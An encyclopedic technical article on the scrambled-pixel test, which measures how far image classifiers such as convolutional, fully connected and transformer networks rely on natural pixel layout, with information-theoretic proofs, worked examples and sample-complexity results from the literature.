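# Recognising images with scrambled pixels as a test of how far a learner depends on natural inputs

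## What the scrambled-pixel test is

The scrambled-pixel test is a machine-learning experiment that measures how far an image-recognition system depends on the ordinary layout of a picture. The experimenter picks one random rearrangement of pixel positions, applies it to every image in a dataset, trains the system on the scrambled images, and compares its accuracy with the same system's accuracy when trained on the original images. Researchers mostly use the test to find out which assumptions about pictures a particular design contains. The test has also come up in an argument between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, over whether human intelligence is general.

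Results differ greatly from one learner to another ("learner" covers any system that improves from examples, including a person). Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, trained two kinds of neural network on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and small photographs of animals and vehicles, then trained both again on scrambled copies. A fully connected network scored almost exactly the same on both versions. A convolutional network did better than the fully connected one on all three ordinary datasets but worse on all three scrambled ones, and its accuracy on the photographs fell from about 89% to 57%. Both networks had the same images and labels, and anyone who knew the rearrangement could undo it, so the convolutional network's drop in accuracy was due to its design.

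### The procedure

Take an image of four pixels and number the positions 1 and 2 along the top, 3 and 4 along the bottom. Now choose a rearrangement: the pixel at position 1 stays put, the one at 2 moves to 3, the one at 3 moves to 4, and the one at 4 moves to 2. An image with brightness values 10, 20, 30 and 40 changes like this:

```
10  20        10  40
30  40   →    20  30
```

Every value survives, but 10 and 40, which sat at opposite corners, are now side by side.

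Suppose the learner has to answer "yes" when the top row is brighter than the bottom row, and "no" otherwise. Each image keeps its label after scrambling, but the two values from the top row end up at positions 1 and 3, which form the left column. A learner that sees only scrambled images therefore has to answer "yes" when the left column is brighter than the right. The new rule is as short and simple as the old one, but whether it is harder to learn depends on the learner.

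In general, an image of *n* pixels is a list *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). A permutation π moves the pixel at each position *i* to a new position π(*i*), with no two pixels landing in the same place, and π*x* is the scrambled image. The experimenter draws π at random once, applies it to every training and test image, leaves the labels unchanged, trains the learner from scratch, and measures its accuracy on the test images. The experimenter also trains and tests a second copy of the learner in the same way on the unscrambled images. In colour images, the three colour values of a pixel move together. Four pixels allow 24 permutations, eight of which only rotate or flip the square. A handwritten digit of 28×28 pixels allows 784 factorial, which has more than 1,900 digits, and a permutation drawn at random from these will almost never keep neighbouring pixels together.

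The test has to measure accuracy on images outside the training set. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that standard networks could fit their training data even when the images were pure noise, so a good score on the training images would show only that the network had memorised them.

The test has gone by several names. Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015), in *How far can we go without convolution*, already treated "permutation-invariant CIFAR-10" as an established benchmark, in which learners classify the CIFAR-10 photographs without using the layout of the pixels. Other versions vary the amount of scrambling. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, scrambled images by swapping a chosen number of pixel pairs, optionally limiting how far apart the two pixels could be. Ivan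 also cut images into square blocks and shuffled the blocks without rearranging the pixels inside them.

Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues (2021), in *Perceiver*, used a milder variant of the test. They applied a single shared permutation to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but tagged each pixel with its original coordinates before moving it. A network could still use the tags to work out where a pixel had come from, and lost only the help that its own architecture would have given. Scores on this variant are therefore not directly comparable with those from the plain test. Jaegle and colleagues also addressed the objection that the exercise is contrived because the true grid is known. They replied that scrambled images stand in for data with no natural two-dimensional grid, such as touch, smell or the scattered points that a laser scanner returns.

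### Fixed or per-image, retrained or frozen

A fixed permutation rearranges the pixels of every training and test image in the same way. A per-image scramble uses a new random rearrangement for each image, and the learner is never told what it is. Zhang and colleagues used both, calling them "shuffled pixels" and "random pixels". With a fixed permutation, the top-left pixel of every image moves to the same place, so a learner can still learn how that place relates to the label. With a per-image scramble, a pixel's position carries no information about the label, and the learner has only the collection of brightness and colour values to use.

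Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, made this comparison on handwritten digits. Scrambling the training and test images with the same permutation did not change a fully connected network's error but raised a convolutional network's. Scrambling them with independent random permutations gave the networks no way to learn how a test image had been produced, and both performed close to chance.

Whether the learner sees scrambled images during training matters just as much. In a retrained test, it trains on scrambled images and is then tested on more of them. In a frozen test, it trains only on natural images and first sees scrambled ones during the test.

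The four-pixel task shows how much these set-ups differ. Suppose the dataset contains all sixteen black-and-white 2×2 images in equal numbers. The top row is brighter in five of them, so a learner that always says "no" gets the other eleven right.

| | Retrained | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed permutation** | Up to 16 of 16. Measures whether the learner can acquire a rule suited to the new layout. | 10 of 16. Measures whether a rule already learned survives the move. |
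| **Per-image scramble** | At most 11 of 16. Measures how much the pixel values reveal without their positions. | About 10.3 of 16 on average. Measures how much a learned rule depends on positions. |

The frozen column assumes a learner that has already mastered the top-row rule. Under the fixed permutation, it still applies that rule although the left-column rule is now correct. The two rules disagree on six images, and the learner does worse than one that always answers "no". This would happen to any learner using the top-row rule, whatever its design, so a frozen test shows little about what a learner could have learned with practice. Under a per-image scramble, a learner can use only the number of white pixels, and no count makes "yes" more likely than "no". The top-left cell is the scrambled-pixel test proper.

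Confusing frozen tests with retrained ones can mislead, particularly when comparing people with networks. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) reports that systematically shuffling natural images preserves their information but prevents the human eye from detecting structure and a network with local connections from learning it. The network had trained on shuffled images but the eye had not, so the human result comes from a frozen test and the network result from a retrained one. The two failures therefore need not have the same cause.

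### Three kinds of network

Most of the experiments use one of three network designs. Each consists of simple arithmetic units with adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs labelled examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its errors.

In a **fully connected network**, each unit in the first layer multiplies every pixel value by a separate weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and the last layer produces a score for each possible label. For a 28×28 image, each first-layer unit has 784 weights, one per pixel. Nothing in the design records which pixels are neighbours, so the 784 pixel values can be listed in any order, as long as the order is the same for every image.

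A unit in a **convolutional network** takes input from only a small window of the image, often 3×3 pixels, so it needs nine weights for a black-and-white picture. The network applies the same learned weights at every position, which is called weight sharing, and records where the pattern they detect, such as a vertical edge, appears. Later layers process the output of earlier ones in the same way, so their units cover increasingly wide regions. The design also assumes locality, meaning that nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones. Locality and weight sharing suit photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same object and an edge looks much the same anywhere in the picture. After a random permutation, a 3×3 window holds nine pixels from all over the original picture, and the window beside it holds a different and mostly unrelated set.

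A **transformer**, a design that came from language processing, breaks its input into units called tokens. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapted it to images by cutting each image into patches of 16×16 pixels and turning each patch into one token, so that an image of 224×224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. In the central operation, called attention, the network uses the contents of each pair of tokens to compute how much one should contribute to the other, then mixes their information accordingly, however far apart they are in the image. Attention ignores order, so each token also gets a position encoding, a set of numbers that represents where in the image it came from. In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' design, the network learns these numbers, starting with no information about the two-dimensional layout. Some locality remains because the 256 pixels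 of a patch enter the network together. Nguyen and colleagues removed that too by making every pixel its own token.

### Inductive bias

A finite set of examples never determines which rule a learner should adopt. For example, a learner might see only two of the four-pixel images, one with a white top row and a black bottom row, labelled "yes", and the reverse, labelled "no". The rules "the top row is brighter", "pixel 1 is white" and "pixel 4 is black" all fit both examples. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some rules over others that fit the training data equally well.

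Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) point out in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that a wide enough fully connected network can represent anything a convolutional one can, since training need only set the surplus weights to zero and make the rest copies of one another. The networks differ in which rule they learn from a given number of examples, and that depends on the architecture and the training method together. The scrambled-pixel test measures this difference when the networks are retrained on scrambled images.

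### Same inputs, different function

An objective is a distribution of inputs, the correct answers, and a rule for counting errors, which together determine a learner's score. Li and colleagues call a distribution of data points with a fixed labelling function a "task", and measure error as the probability of a wrong label. The permuted objective uses the same images and labels, but rearranges the pixels of every image by the same fixed permutation.

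Let *f*(*x*) be the correct label of the natural image *x*. A scrambled image *z* = π*x* keeps the label of the image it came from. Applying the inverse permutation π⁻¹ recovers the original image, *x* = π⁻¹*z*, so the correct label of *z* is *f*(π⁻¹*z*). The learner still receives lists of *n* numbers, with no indication that the pixels have been moved, but it must now learn the function *f*(π⁻¹*x*) instead of *f*(*x*). In the four-pixel example, *f*(*x*) compares the rows and *f*(π⁻¹*x*) compares the columns.

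This equivalence is exact for the sixteen black-and-white images. Scrambling turns the set into itself, each image remains as common as it was, and the only change is that six images swap labels. Scrambling photographs also changes the distribution of inputs, because a scrambled photograph looks like noise and almost no natural photograph does. In Li and colleagues' notation, transforming the inputs gives both a new labelling function and a new distribution of inputs. For photographs, "the same inputs" therefore means the same space of possible images, and a drop in accuracy does not by itself show whether the new function or the new distribution caused it.

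With that qualification, each permutation supplies another objective with the same number of pixels, the same labels and the same best possible score, and the test compares a learner's performance across these objectives. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, state this link formally, crediting earlier work by Andrew Ng. If a training method treats all permutations alike and can learn *f*, it can also learn every function that permutes the input and then applies *f*. They also prove that such a method cannot efficiently learn some functions when it trains by a noisy form of gradient descent (the usual step-by-step adjustment of weights), because learning one of them would mean being able to learn too varied a family of functions.

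The natural objective is the one whose inputs have the structure the learner was designed or evolved for, such as photographs in their ordinary layout. Which objective is natural therefore depends on the learner. For example, the scrambled layout would be natural for a convolutional network with extra wiring at the input that undoes π before the first filter. This network would do exactly as well on scrambled photographs as an ordinary convolutional network does on ordinary photographs, and it would have trouble with ordinary photographs.

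What counts as a natural input for people depends on their evolution as well as their experience. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that evolution honed human abilities for survival in the physical world, and that an algorithm likewise succeeds by fitting its target problem well. Engineers deliberately designed convolutional networks to suit images. A fully connected network favours no pixel layout over any other, so for it "natural" describes only where the images came from.

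## What a fixed permutation preserves and what it destroys

A drop in accuracy after scrambling counts against a learner only if a perfect learner would score the same on the original and scrambled images. A perfect learner would score the same under a fixed permutation, because every permutation has an inverse.

### Why no information is lost

Let *X* be a natural image drawn at random, *Y* its label, and *Z* = π*X* the scrambled image. The mutual information between image and label measures how many bits of uncertainty about the label disappear, on average, when someone sees the image:

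*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

The sum runs over all pairs of an image *x* and a label *y*. Since π never turns two different images into the same one, π*x* occurs with label *y* exactly as often as *x* does. The sum for *Z* therefore contains the same terms as the sum for *X* in a different order, and *I*(*Z*; *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*).

A second proof uses the data processing inequality, the theorem that no computation on *X* can raise its mutual information with *Y*. Scrambling is a computation on *X*, so *I*(*Z*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*). Unscrambling is a computation on *Z*, so *I*(*X*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *Y*). The two are therefore equal. This proof requires only that the transformation have an inverse, so it also applies to mirror images, colour negatives and encryption with a fixed key.

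The lowest achievable error rate, known as the Bayes error, stays the same too. For any rule *g* that labels natural images, a rule that undoes the permutation and then applies *g* makes the same mistakes on the scrambled images. Likewise, for any rule *h* that labels scrambled images, the rule *h*(π*x*) makes the same mistakes on natural ones. The same error rates are therefore possible on both versions, including the lowest. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves this result for invertible transformations in general. The general proof also has to account for transformations that stretch some regions of the input space and shrink others, which permutations don't do.

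In the four-pixel task from the previous section, five of the sixteen equally likely images have the label "yes", so the uncertainty about the label is 0.90 bits. The image determines the label, so the mutual information between them is also 0.90 bits, before and after a fixed permutation.

Both proofs fail for per-image scrambles, because no single π⁻¹ reverses them all. Different natural images can also become the same scrambled image. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) explains that transforming the input can never lower the Bayes error but can raise it. Its example is the absolute value function, which maps both −3 and 3 to 3 and so merges classes that differed only in sign. A per-image scramble similarly merges all images made of the same pixel values. In the four-pixel task, only the number of white pixels remains, and it carries 0.15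 bits about the label, too little to improve on always answering "no". If the experimenter supplied each image's permutation along with the scrambled image, the two together would carry the full 0.90 bits.

### What survives

A row of eight pixels contains a bright bar, and a second row contains the same bar moved one step to the right. The permutation below moves the pixels at positions 1 through 8 to positions 5, 8, 7, 2, 4, 1, 3 and 6, respectively.

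```
              natural               scrambled
bar           2 2 9 9 9 2 2 2   →   2 9 2 9 2 2 9 2
shifted bar   2 2 2 9 9 9 2 2   →   9 9 2 9 2 2 2 2
```

A permutation preserves the number of pixels at each brightness level (the brightness histogram), and therefore the average brightness and the contrast. For example, an image with three pixels of brightness 9 and five of brightness 2 still has three 9s and five 2s after scrambling. Li and Lo (2009), in *Optimal quantitative cryptanalysis of permutation-only multimedia ciphers against plaintext attacks*, point out that a similar property is a weakness in an image cipher that scrambles the bits encoding the brightness values. The numbers of 0s and 1s stay the same, which reveals something about the original image.

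The distance between any two images also survives. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences at each position, and applying the same permutation to both images only changes the order in which they are added. The two natural rows differ by 7 in two places, for a squared distance of 98, and so do the two scrambled rows. If two photographs of ships were closer to each other than to a photograph of a frog, they still are. Ivan gives this as the reason his convolutional network stayed well above chance on scrambled photographs, which kept the similarities within a class and the differences between classes.

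The third survivor concerns how pixels vary together across a dataset. The covariance matrix *C* has a row and a column for each pixel, and each entry records how strongly two pixels rise and fall together. Its eigenvectors are patterns of brightness across the image that vary independently of one another (in the sense of being uncorrelated), and the matching eigenvalues give the amount of variation along each pattern. If *P* is the matrix that carries out the permutation, the scrambled images have covariance matrix *PCP*ᵀ. Suppose *v* is an eigenvector of *C* with eigenvalue λ. Since *P*ᵀ*P* is the identity matrix,

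(*PCP*ᵀ)(*Pv*) = *PCv* = λ(*Pv*)

so the scrambled pattern *Pv* is an eigenvector of the new matrix with the same eigenvalue. If fifty patterns captured 90% of the variation in the natural images, fifty patterns still do.

A fixed permutation also preserves the correlations between particular pixels. Two pixels that always had similar brightness still do, but they may now be at opposite ends of the image.

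### What is destroyed

A permutation destroys the link between how close two pixels are and how alike they are. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes Daniel Ruderman's explanation of this link. He treated two pixels on the same object as almost equally correlated however far apart they are, and two pixels on different objects as uncorrelated. Correlation then falls with distance because pixels farther apart are more likely to be on different objects. After a random permutation, two adjacent positions hold a random pair of pixels from the original image, so their expected covariance is the average over all pairs. A 28×28 image has 1,512 pairs of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels, and on average only about seven are still adjacent after a random permutation. For a 224×224 image, it is about eight out of 99,904.

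A fixed permutation also destroys edges. Each natural row above has one step from dark to bright, at the left end of the bar. A filter that detects such steps would respond once to each natural row, three times to the first scrambled row and once to the second, but its responses to the scrambled rows would not mark the end of a bar.

Finally, scrambling destroys the regularity that an object keeps the same pattern of pixels when it shifts. In the natural rows, the bar keeps its shape as it moves. In the scrambled rows, the bright pixels are at positions 2, 4 and 7 before the move and at 1, 2 and 4 after it, and no shift turns one set into the other. If *S* shifts an image one step, the scrambled version of the shifted image is π*Sx* = (π*S*π⁻¹)(π*x*). Moving the object still rearranges the scrambled image in a fixed way, π*S*π⁻¹, but this rearrangement is no longer a shift, so a network designed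 for shifts does not benefit from it. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this loss harms networks with shared weights in addition to the harm from losing locality.

*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) starts from the observation that two neighbouring pixels should covary about equally on the left and right sides of a picture. Because covariances stay about the same under such shifts, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are approximately waves of light and dark, and in photographs the slow waves account for most of the variation. Scrambling the pixels keeps the eigenvalues but turns the waves into patterns that look like noise.

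### The cost of specifying a permutation

Picking one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits, so specifying a permutation of *n* pixels takes log₂(*n*!) bits, or roughly *n* log₂ *n* − 1.44*n*. The first term allows log₂ *n* bits for each pixel's position, and the second subtracts the bits saved because earlier pixels have already taken some positions. The table compares this total with the most information that the training labels could carry, which is log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits per image with ten classes and log₂ 1,000 = 10 bits with a thousand.

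| Training set | Pixels per image | Bits to specify a permutation | Bits in the labels, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 images, 10 classes) | 784 | 6,400 | 199,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (50,000 images, 10 classes) | 1,024 | 8,800 | 166,000 |
| ImageNet photographs (1.28 million images, 1,000 classes) | 50,176 | 711,000 | 12.8 million |

In each case, specifying the permutation takes less than 6% as many bits as the labels contain. The learner also needs the labels to learn what the classes look like, so it can't use all of those bits to work out the permutation. But the images also contain evidence about the permutation, and some methods recover the layout from the pixel values without labels.

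These figures are for an arbitrary permutation. Some permutations have much shorter descriptions but can be just as disruptive. *Kaleidoscope* (2020) rearranges a 32×32 image by writing each row and column number in binary and reversing the digits. Row 1 (00001) moves to row 16 (10000) while row 0 stays where it is, so the two neighbours end up half an image apart. One sentence describes the whole rearrangement, whereas an arbitrary one needs about 8,800 bits. Because there are so few short strings of bits, fewer than one permutation in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than log₂(*n*!). This matters for any comparison of learners that gives simpler objectives more weight.

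A learner may be unable to use the information in the labels even when there is enough of it. Suppose a learner already classifies ordinary digits perfectly and lacks only the permutation. It could test every candidate by unscrambling all 60,000 training images, classifying them, and rejecting the candidate if any label came out wrong. A candidate that would misclassify more than 7.5% of digits has a chance of less than 0.925⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰, about 1 in 10²⁰³¹, of passing. There are about 10¹⁹³⁰ candidates, so the chance that any bad one passes is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The labels are therefore enough to find a permutation that works well. (For ImageNet, the same calculation guarantees an error of at most 32%.) But no computer could check 10¹⁹³⁰ candidates, so a practical learner needs another way to find a good rule. With only 1,000 labelled digits, this method would fail even with unlimited computing,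 because the labels would carry at most 3,300 bits, about half of what it takes to specify the permutation.

How easily a permutation can be recovered depends on the kind of evidence as well as the amount. A learner in the scrambled-pixel test never sees the same image before and after scrambling, but Li and Lo considered an attacker who has some of these pairs. For each position in the original images, the attacker lists the brightness values, one from each image, and looks for a scrambled position with the same list. With 256 brightness levels, two well-chosen images give 65,536 possible lists, enough for every pixel of a 224×224 image to have its own. Ordinary photographs take more, because many of their pixels have similar values. In an experiment that scrambled the individual bits of 256×256 images, Li and Lo recovered most of the visible content of a photograph from 20 pairs, although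 only 36% of the pixel values were exactly right.

### Equal information, unequal difficulty

An objective's difficulty depends on the learner, its data and the available computation, as well as on the information in the images. Mutual information measures only the last of these. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) describes it as the improvement in prediction that the best possible classifier gets from seeing the input, but a real learner may be unable to find or even represent that classifier.

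Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version of mutual information for observers with limited computation. They fix a family *V* of prediction rules available to the observer. Each rule assigns probabilities to the labels and incurs a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct label. The usable information is the lowest average penalty that any rule in *V* can achieve without seeing the input, minus the lowest it can achieve with the input. If *V* contains every possible rule, this equals the ordinary mutual information.

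Suppose an observer of the four-pixel images must answer using only the brightness of the top row minus that of the bottom row. On natural images this difference determines the label, so the observer gets all 0.90 bits. After the fixed permutation, the label depends on the columns, and the same difference gives only 0.15 bits. The scrambled images still contain 0.90 bits about the label, but this observer gets no more from them than any observer could get from a per-image scramble. An observer that could compare any two pairs of pixels would still get all 0.90 bits. More generally, a fixed permutation preserves usable information whenever *V* contains every version of each of its rules with the input positions rearranged, as it does for some learners.

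Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted text, which has the same mutual information with any label as the original text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, similarly argue that whether data look random or structured depends on the observer's computing power. Their clearest example is a strong pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output no reasonably fast algorithm can distinguish from true randomness without the starting key. A fixed permutation hides much less, because distances between images and correlations between pixels remain easy to compute. A learner that fails on scrambled images is therefore missing structure that a modest amount of computing could find.

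*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) reports training a neural network to remove noise from 100,000 photographs of faces, all scrambled by the same random permutation. The best possible method does equally well on scrambled and ordinary faces, because it can unscramble the image, remove the noise and scramble it again. The trained network did much worse on the scrambled ones. It had still learned something about faces. When the researchers unscrambled the patterns it used, they found that the patterns followed facial features, though less cleanly than those of a network trained on ordinary photographs.

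The difference between learners can show up even before training. Zhang and Louis estimated how likely a network with random weights is to fit the labels of 10,000 handwritten digits, and used this to calculate an upper limit on its expected error. A lower limit means the design suits the data better. Scrambling the pixels raised the limit for a convolutional network from 0.101 to 0.170, but left it at 0.142 for a fully connected network. The convolutional design was therefore the better suited of the two only when the digits were unscrambled.

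## Learners that cannot tell scrambled images from natural ones

Scrambling left Zhang and Louis's error limit for the fully connected network unchanged, and this did not depend on the dataset. A fully connected network trained in the usual way is permutation-indifferent, meaning that its expected accuracy after training is the same under every fixed permutation of the pixels. The proof relies on the first layer, the only one that receives the pixels.

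### Why a fully connected network is indifferent

Write the first layer's weights as a matrix *W*, with a row for each unit and a column for each pixel. The layer computes *Wx* from the image *x*, and the later layers work only from *Wx*. With *P* again as the permutation matrix, the scrambled image is *Px*. Now rearrange the columns of *W* to match the pixels, which gives *WP*ᵀ, and leave the later layers alone. Since *P*ᵀ*P* is the identity matrix,

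(*WP*ᵀ)(*Px*) = *Wx*

Each weight multiplies the same pixel value as before, so every unit in the rearranged network has the same output as in the original.

Training preserves this match. The gradient measures how the error changes with each weight. For a first-layer weight, it is the error signal at the unit times the value of the pixel that the weight multiplies, or δ*x*ᵀ for the whole layer, where δ lists the units' error signals. The rearranged network has the same outputs and so the same δ. Its gradient is δ(*Px*)ᵀ = (δ*x*ᵀ)*P*ᵀ, which is the original gradient with its columns rearranged. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η:

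*WP*ᵀ − η(δ*x*ᵀ)*P*ᵀ = (*W* − ηδ*x*ᵀ)*P*ᵀ

After the gradient step, the rearranged network is still the original with its first-layer columns rearranged, and the later layers receive identical gradients in both networks. The same holds at every further step, so after training the original network gives each test image the same answer that the rearranged network gives its scrambled copy.

In a numerical example of one training step, a classifier scores a two-pixel image by taking the weighted sum of its pixels. The target score is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The error is ½(score − 1)², so the gradient for each weight is (score − 1) times the value of its pixel.

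| | Natural | Pixels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Starting weights | (0.2, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.2) |
| Score | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient | (−1.4, −0.7) | (−0.7, −1.4) |
| Weights after one step | (0.34, −0.03) | (−0.03, 0.34) |
| New score | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In a real experiment, the computer draws the starting weights at random instead of rearranging them to match the pixels. If the swapped run also started from (0.2, −0.1), its score would be 0 before the step and 0.5 after it, so the two runs would differ. But if the computer draws each weight independently from the same distribution, (0.2, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.2) are equally likely starting points, and so are *W* and *WP*ᵀ in general. Every possible run on natural images therefore has an equally likely counterpart on scrambled images with the same accuracy. Single runs can still differ, just as two runs on natural images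 can, but the average accuracy over all possible runs is the same for natural and scrambled images.

### What the proof requires

Li and colleagues give three conditions that are together enough to ensure that a learner trained step by step cannot tell scrambled images from natural ones. First, for every rearrangement of the inputs, some rearrangement of the weights must restore the outputs. Second, updating the weights and then rearranging them must give the same result as rearranging them and then updating. Third, the rearrangement must leave the distribution of starting weights unchanged. For a fully connected network, this third condition matters only in the first layer.

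Most common training methods qualify. Adam and AdaGrad give each weight its own step size, based on its past gradients, but that step size stays with its weight when the columns are reordered. Penalties on the sum of the squared weights (L2) or of their absolute values (L1) also qualify, because reordering the weights does not change either sum.

A learner may be able to tell scrambled images from natural ones if any part of its setup treats some pixel positions differently from others. Examples are starting weights that are larger near the centre of the image, weights carried over from training on ordinary photographs, and a penalty on differences between the weights of neighbouring pixels. Data augmentation can have the same effect if it is applied after scrambling, because a crop of a scrambled image is not a scrambled copy of any ordinary crop. Cropping or mirroring the images before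 scrambling them does not cause this problem.

Convolution fails the first condition, because no rearrangement of nine shared weights can compensate for a random permutation of the image. In *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023) give a similar proof for transformers, rearranging the tokens and the numbers inside each token. The proof covers attention and most other standard operations, but not sliding-window operations such as convolution. They did not rearrange raw pixels, but a transformer with single-pixel tokens is also unaffected by pixel rearrangement if it learns its position encodings from independent random starting values.

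### Nearest neighbours and kernels

Some learners give the same results on scrambled and natural images in every run, not only on average. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a test image the label of the closest training image. Scrambling every image with the same permutation preserves the distances between them, so the classifier picks the same training image, and makes the same mistakes, whether or not the images are scrambled.

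Kernel methods work from a function *K*(*x*, *z*) that measures how similar two images are. In kernel regression, the score of a test image *x* is

*K*(*x*, *X*) *K*(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ *y*

where *K*(*x*, *X*) lists its similarity to each training image, *K*(*X*, *X*) holds the similarities among the training images, and *y* lists their labels. The pixels enter only through *K*. If *K* depends only on distance, as in the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖*x* − *z*‖²/σ²), scrambling changes nothing. The bar and the shifted bar in the previous section were a squared distance of 98 apart in both layouts, so with σ² = 98 their similarity is 0.37 in both. A kernel that blurred the images before comparing them would not be indifferent, because blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours.

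Rotating the pixel space also preserves every distance, although it changes an image far more drastically than a permutation does. It replaces each pixel value with a weighted mixture of all the pixel values. (This is not the same as turning the picture on its side.) Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learner rotationally invariant if its predictions stay the same when all the training and test inputs undergo the same rotation. His examples include kernel classifiers called support vector machines, with linear, polynomial or Gaussian kernels, and neural networks that start from Gaussian weights. Decision trees that test one input at a time are not rotationally invariant, because a rotation spreads that input across all the others. They are still permutation-indifferent if they break ties between equally good inputs at random.

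### The cost in training examples

A learner that does equally well on every pixel layout cannot benefit from the natural one. Theorists measure this disadvantage by sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error.

Ng proved such a result for rotationally invariant learners. In his task, each input is a list of *n* numbers, and the label depends only on whether the first number exceeds a threshold. For some distribution of inputs, any rotationally invariant learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to *n*/ε to reach error ε. The proof uses a known result about linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold. For any learner, some linear rule in *n* dimensions takes at least that many examples to learn. A suitable rotation turns the weighted sum into the first number alone. Since a rotationally invariant learner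 does equally well before and after the rotation, it needs just as many examples for the apparently easy task.

Logistic regression is a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. If it uses an L1 penalty, the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Ng trained it with an L1 penalty and with an L2 penalty on 100 examples, where only one of up to 1,000 inputs was relevant. The error stayed low with the L1 penalty but approached 50% with the L2 penalty.

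This gap comes from the L2 version's much larger symmetry under rotation. It does not measure the effect of ignoring layout, because both versions do that. The L1 version still has to learn which input matters, but picking one of 784 pixels takes only 9.6 bits.

Li and colleagues compared fully connected networks with convolutional ones, and proved separate results for the two symmetries. For rotations (together with reflections), the task was to decide whether, among 2*d* numbers drawn independently from a bell curve, the squares of the first *d* add up to more than the squares of the rest. A fully connected network of any depth or width, trained by ordinary gradient descent from Gaussian weights, needs a number of examples that grows with *d*². For a two-layer convolutional network, the number needed does not depend on *d*. The *d*² arises because specifying a rotation in *d* dimensions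 takes *d*(*d* − 1)/2 numbers, and a learner with this symmetry must be able to learn every rotated version of the task. In an experiment on 32×32 colour images, the label recorded which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares. Convolutional networks did better than fully connected ones on both random noise and CIFAR-10 photographs.

Adam breaks the rotational symmetry, so this bound does not apply to networks trained with Adam. Li and colleagues therefore built another task, for which their proof uses only permutations. Each image is a ring of *d* pixels, two of them white and the rest black. The learner has to decide whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one pixel between them.

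Suppose the strip has ten pixels and the learner has seen two examples: pixels 1 and 2 white, labelled "adjacent", and pixels 3 and 5 white, labelled "apart". It must classify two test images, one with pixels 7 and 8 white and the other with pixels 7 and 9 white. Swapping pixels 8 and 9 turns each test image into the other but leaves both training images unchanged. If rearranging the pixels in the same way in every training and test image does not change a learner's predictions, as is true on average of a fully connected network, the learner must answer "adjacent" with the same probability for both test images. It will therefore be wrong half the time on this pair.

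Only training images that light up pixels in the same region as a test image can help the learner classify it, so the learner needs examples from all along the strip. The proof shows that it needs at least *d*/10 examples to reach an average error of 25% on a strip of *d* pixels, or 79 examples for 784 pixels. A two-layer convolutional network can apply what it learns at one position to all the others, so nine examples are enough for zero error with 99% probability, whatever the length of the strip. This assumes that training finds weights that fit the data, which the proof does not establish for gradient descent.

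These tasks show that the disadvantage can be large, but they are too artificial to predict its size on photographs. Recent work has begun to separate its causes. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) compared convolutional learners with locally connected ones, which have the same windows but separate weights at each position. The inputs had *P* positions, each with a large number *D* of features, and a fixed convolutional network supplied the labels.

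When the positions were statistically independent, both learners followed the same path, but the locally connected one took exactly *P* times as many steps, with a new example at each step. Locality also reduced the number of examples needed. A convolutional learner needed a number proportional to *D* when its windows were the right size, and *D* log *D* when they were larger.

When positions were correlated, the locally connected network ended with the lower error if labels were noisy and learning rates were equal. When Mori and Weber tuned each learning rate to the length of training, the locally connected network had the lower error early on, but the convolutional network did better later. Pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so the *P*-fold saving is probably too optimistic for them. The correlated model is also simplified, because it makes every pair of positions equally correlated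 regardless of distance.

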